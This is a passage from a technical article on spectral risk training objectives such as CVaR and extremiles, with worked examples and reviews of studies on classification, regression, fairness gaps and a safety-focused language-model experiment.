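*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the result for CVaR. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar one for the worst-case average loss over all distributions within a fixed f-divergence of the training distribution. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. This objective is not a spectral risk, because the weight it gives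 each example depends on the sizes of the losses and not just on their ranks. It still ranks classifiers by error rate as long as the worst-case error is below 1, so choosing a regularisation strength by worst-case error selects the model with the lowest ordinary error.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by randomising the classifier's predictions. Suppose five classifiers are each right on 90% of examples, and at most one of them is wrong on any example. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, half of the examples have an expected loss of 0.2 and the rest have 0. The CVaR of the expected loss at level 0.9 is then 0.2, compared with 1 for each classifier alone, and the extremile of order 2 falls from 0.19 to 0.15. In general, an expected loss between 0 and 1 with mean p has a CVaR at level q of at most min(1, p/(1 − q)). A deterministic classifier with error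 rate p reaches this maximum at every level, so randomising at the same error rate never raises a spectral risk.

The benefit is limited to each person's chance of an error before the prediction is made. One in ten predictions is still wrong, and the people who receive the wrong ones bear the full loss. In this example a majority vote of the five classifiers does better, because it gets every example right. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares only classifiers within one class, and the vote may lie outside that class.

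Zhai and colleagues build such mixtures by repeatedly reweighting the examples, training a classifier on each weighting, and then finding the mixing probabilities that minimise CVaR. On four benchmark datasets, the mixtures had better tail performance than deterministic training.

### When the loss measures confidence

Classifiers normally train on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy because the zero-one loss gives no useful gradient. Cross-entropy also depends on the model's confidence, so classifiers with the same error rate can have very different loss distributions. Liu and colleagues compared five pretrained ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 69.0% and 69.8%. Their mean cross-entropy ranged from 1.25 to 1.83, and the variance of the loss, calculated from the reported figures, ranged from about 6 to 25. Inception had by far the highest variance, although it was more accurate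 than two of the other models.

A model can reduce its tail loss just by becoming less confident, without changing any of its decisions. Suppose a two-class model is wrong on 5% of cases and always assigns a probability of 99% to the class it predicts. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, so its CVaR at level 0.9 is 2.31. If it made the same predictions with a probability of 51%, the CVaR would be 0.69.

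A steep spectrum rewards this hedging, so the probabilities become too cautious. Consider a classifier that is right on 88% of cases and equally confident on all of them. The calculation for mislabelled examples in the section on choosing the weighting also applies here. It gives a best confidence of 88% under the mean, but 77% under the extremile of order 2 and 50% under CVaR at level 0.9.

Even a useless model that predicts 50% for every case can minimize CVaR in two-class classification. When a two-class model is wrong, it has given the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so its log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If every available classifier is wrong on at least a share 1 − q of cases, the worst 1 − q of each classifier's losses are all at least log 2, and so is their average, the CVaR at level q. The model that always predicts 50% has a CVaR of exactly log 2, so no classifier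 beats it. At level 0.9, this happens on any two-class task where the lowest achievable error rate is 10% or more.

Liu and colleagues show something close to this in a toy problem with two input features. A logistic regression trained on the average loss predicted a wide range of probabilities and had extremely high losses on a few examples. One trained on the mean of the worst 5% of losses predicted about 0.5 everywhere.

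Hu and colleagues study the cases between these extremes. They prove that some minimiser of their worst-case objective predicts the same classes as the classifier with the lowest error rate, provided the model can be any function, the distribution is known and the loss is a standard surrogate. For models with a single output, they also prove that any point where worst-case training can settle is one where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle.

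The same construction works for a spectral risk. At a trained model with no tied losses, the rank weights are a non-decreasing function of the loss ℓ. We can define a new loss whose derivative with respect to ℓ equals the rank weight, and its average has a zero gradient at the same parameters. For CVaR, the new loss is max(ℓ − z, 0)/(1 − q), where z is the threshold at the trained model. Spectral training of a classifier thus amounts to average-loss training with a surrogate that is more sensitive to outliers. The case for spectral training is stronger in regression, because models are normally tested on the loss they were trained on, so lowering its tail is the actual goal. Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can still do a lot of damage in regression.

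### When the model has to compromise

The effect of the spectrum is clearest when the model can't fit everyone. Suppose the correct output is 0 for 80% of people and 1 for the other 20%, and the model must give everyone the same prediction w. The next table shows the best w for squared loss.

| Objective | Best w | Loss on the 80% | Loss on the 20% | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
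| Extremile, r = 2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The smaller group's loss falls, but the larger group's loss and the mean loss rise. If the model had an input that revealed which group a person belongs to, it could predict 0 and 1 correctly, and all three objectives would choose the same model. Adding that input would help the smaller group more than any spectrum could. The table would also look the same if the 20% were recording errors, in which case moving the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5 would only make the predictions worse.

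### When the model fits every training example

If a model class contains a model with zero loss on every training example, that model has zero risk under every spectrum. An overparameterised model, which has more parameters than training examples, usually has many such solutions, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them. The solution that training reaches then depends on the path it takes.

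*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes regression with squared loss. It covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses, with weights that may change at every step. For a linear model, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change from the starting point is a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the data. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero, including equal weights, therefore produces the same model from a given starting point.

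To prove that the loss does go to zero, they assume that each example's weight approaches a positive limit. CVaR can violate this assumption, because examples below the threshold have weight 0 and the set of examples above it can keep changing. Spectral weights don't need it, however. Let e be the gap between the current parameters and the solution, and let rᵢ be the error on example i. For inputs of length at most 1 and a step size η between 0 and 2, a step on the whole training set lowers the squared length of e by at least

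η(2 − η)(q₁r₁² + … + qₙrₙ²),

where the q's are the rank weights. Larger weights go with larger errors, so the weighted sum is at least the plain average of the squared errors. With linearly independent inputs, that average is at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of e. The gap therefore shrinks by a constant factor or more at every step, and training on any spectral risk, including CVaR, ends at the same model as ordinary training.

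Zhai and colleagues checked their result on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed group weights and a method that raises the weight of the worse-performing group all reached the same parameters. They also prove a version for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models. For any input of length at most 1, the difference between the final outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks shrinks like the width to the power −1/4. The proof requires a smooth activation function, a last layer initialised at zero, a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive limits, so it covers neither ReLU networks nor CVaR.

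Stopping training early is one way to keep the effect of the weighting, because different weightings can reach the same final model by different paths. For example, suppose two training inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with initial errors of 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.5. After three steps with equal weights, the errors are 0.84 and 0.42. With all the weight on the larger loss, they are both 0.5. The errors are more even under the second weighting at this point, but with further training both go to zero under either weighting.

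Regularisation can also keep the losses away from zero, by penalising large parameters. According to Zhai and colleagues, it changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly. They also cite experiments in which worst-case methods without regularisation fell back to the test performance of ordinary training after enough epochs. In two broader comparisons on real applications, such methods mostly failed to improve on ordinary training.

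### Linear classifiers on held-out data

Interpolation is less of a concern for a linear classifier with many more examples than input features. Hu and colleagues tested this setting on eight datasets, using cross-entropy loss, 50 random splits per dataset and a regularisation strength chosen by cross-validation. They compared ordinary training with two worst-case methods. In one, the adversary could reweight individual examples, and in the other it could reweight only known groups. Both methods limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence to 0.5.

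Four datasets have hidden groups, created by merging several original classes into one. The table gives each method's ordinary test error and its test error after the worst allowed reweighting of the groups, both in percent.

| Dataset | Average loss | Reweighted examples | Reweighted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 19.0 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 37.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 / 62.1 | 44.2 / 66.2 | 40.7 / 50.5 |
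| Letters | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Reweighting examples raised both the worst-case and the ordinary error on every dataset. Reweighting groups lowered the worst-case error by 3 to 12 points and raised the ordinary error by 4 to 17 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that reweighting examples did poorly because it is sensitive to outliers. A spectral risk also reweights individual examples, though by rank, so these results are evidence against using it when the goal is a low error rate in each group. If the data record the groups, it is better to use them.

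Holland and Haress got more encouraging results with the exponential spectrum at ρ = 1. They trained multi-class logistic regression for 50 epochs on several benchmark datasets and repeated each run on ten random shuffles of the data. On every dataset, their faster method had a lower error rate than ordinary training, even where ordinary training had the lower spectral risk.

That combination makes it doubtful that the spectrum caused the improvement. The extra gradient term described in the section on algorithms also makes the method's weights too large on average. For exponentially distributed losses and an accurately fitted distribution, they average 1.26, so the method's steps are about a quarter longer than those of ordinary training at the same nominal step size. Holland and Haress fixed the step sizes before running any experiments, which avoids selective tuning but leaves open whether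 ordinary training would have done as well with longer steps.

In their wildlife-image experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features and compared the test-loss quantiles of the spectrally trained models with those of a model trained on the average loss. The medians were similar, but the average-loss model could have much higher losses above the median. Training on CVaR lowered the quantiles above about the 0.95 level and generally raised the others. Training on the extremile or the exponential spectrum generally gave lower losses than training on the average loss throughout the distribution. On short texts labelled with one of six emotions, all three spectra gave similar results and avoided the large tail losses produced by training on the average loss.

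An improvement at every quantile is surprising, because the model with the lowest average training loss can't be worse than another model at every quantile of the training losses, or its mean would be higher. The gain on the wildlife images must therefore come from better generalisation, or from a regulariser that kept the average-loss model from fitting the training data closely enough. Ordinary training with stronger or weaker regularisation might produce the same gain, so the experiment is better evidence that spectral risk changes the shape of the tail than that it lowers the loss at every quantile.

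### Fairness and shifted populations

Ge and Jiang measured whether spectral training narrows gaps between racial groups in linear models. For predicting employment from census data, the gap is the difference between two groups in the share of employed people whom the model correctly identifies. For predicting students' grades, the gap is the sum of the distances between each group's average prediction and the overall average. The table shows the range of gaps across four training algorithms for each spectrum.

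| Objective | Employment gap (percentage points) | Grade gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.09 | 0.0519 |
| CVaR | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.0389 to 0.0402 |
| Exponential | 1.77 to 2.47 | 0.0412 to 0.0418 |
| Extremile | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.0438 to 0.0442 |

Most of the gaps are smaller than under the average loss, but the best spectrum for employment is the worst for grades. The four algorithms minimise the same objective, so the differences between them come from incomplete optimisation and chance. Under the exponential spectrum, they differ by 0.7 percentage points, a third of the original gap.

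A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has a gap of zero on both measures, and the hedging described above moves predictions in that direction. Interpreting the gaps therefore also requires each group's test error, which Ge and Jiang's table doesn't include.

Ge and Jiang also trained employment models on data from California and tested them on Connecticut, Hawaii, West Virginia and Florida. Models trained on CVaR often had higher accuracy and smaller gaps than the model trained on average loss, though they describe performance in other states as hard to predict. These results are more informative than the table because they show accuracy and the gap together.

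A third test used Amazon reviews, with different reviewers in the training and test sets. Models predicted star ratings from one to five and were scored by their error rate on the rating they predicted worst. That error rate was about 80% under CVaR and between 75% and 77% under the extremile. Random guessing has an error rate of 80% on every rating, so even the best of these models did little better than chance on its worst rating. The test compared only algorithms for spectral risk, with no average-loss baseline.

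### Deep networks and language models

Liu and colleagues evaluated each of their VGG-16 image classifiers on the objective it was trained on. For the classifier trained on the average loss, they measured all four objectives. They did five runs of each. Lowering the mean loss didn't necessarily lower the other risks. The experiment doesn't show that the spectrally trained networks had a better tail, because that requires evaluating both kinds of network on the same risk.

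Chittepu and colleagues make that comparison in a language-model experiment, though they apply the spectrum to a learned cost of harm during reinforcement learning. They trained three seeds per weighting and compared each model with the Safe RLHF baseline on the spectral risk it was trained on. The risk was lower than the baseline's by 57 with the CVaR weighting (standard deviation 10 across seeds) and by 22 ± 10 with the exponential weighting. With the linear weighting, which is the extremile of order 2, it was higher by 0.5 ± 12, so there was no measurable gain. The weights are not normalised, so the sizes of these differences are not comparable across weightings.

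Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for grading the results, so a separate judge is a useful check. They also had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful of two responses to prompts from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The model with exponential weighting beat the baseline on 28% of prompts, lost on 20% and tied on the rest. The model with CVaR weighting won on 29% and lost on 25%, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. Its responses also scored lower on helpfulness than the baseline's. The evidence for a safety gain is therefore fairly good when measured by the cost model and weaker when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

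### How to judge a training run

The baseline should be ordinary training, tuned as thoroughly as the spectral run, with the step size, regularisation and number of epochs chosen by spectral risk on validation data. For a classifier, the tuning should also include a temperature, a single number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Changing the temperature doesn't change any predicted class, so tuning it shows how much of the tail improvement can come from hedging alone. Error rates, broken down by group where the data include group labels, show whether any decisions improved.

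Comparing two models' full quantile curves is more informative than comparing one number. The difference between their spectral risks is the area between the curves, weighted by the spectrum, so one plot covers every spectrum. Subtracting model B's sorted losses from model A's in the first section gives −0.6 five times, then −0.5, −0.5, −0.2, 0.6 and 3.6. The plot would show that B is worse at eight of the ten ranks and much better at the top one.

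The high-quantile end of such a plot is noisy. With 10,000 test examples, only about ten losses lie above the 0.999-quantile, and a 95% confidence interval for that quantile runs roughly from the 17th largest loss to the 4th largest. Because both models are tested on the same examples, the learner can resample the examples and recompute the difference between the curves each time, which is usually more precise than resampling separately for each model. The confidence limits from the previous section are appropriate for a guarantee about one finished model.

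Several seeds are also necessary, and each should change the initialisation and, if possible, the data split. In the language-model experiment, the share of safe responses was five points lower with the VaR weighting than with the baseline, but the standard deviation of the VaR result across three seeds was 10 points. A single run could therefore have shown the VaR weighting ahead of the baseline or far behind it.

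The last step is to check the labels of both models' highest-loss examples, as recommended earlier, including those in the test set, because wrong test labels distort the comparison. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a two-class model that always gives 99.9% probability to the true class has a CVaR of 6.9 at level 0.99. A model that makes the same predictions with 90% confidence has a CVaR of 2.3 and looks much better, although every example in the tail is mislabeled.

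If most of the high-loss examples are junk, the weights should not increase with the loss. Mehta and colleagues show this in a clustering task, separating images of the digits 1 and 3 when a third of the training images showed other digits. Equal weights gave an accuracy of 96.3% on new images of the two digits. Ignoring the largest losses raised it to 97.3%, and a reversed extremile, whose weights fall as the losses grow, raised it to 97.8%.
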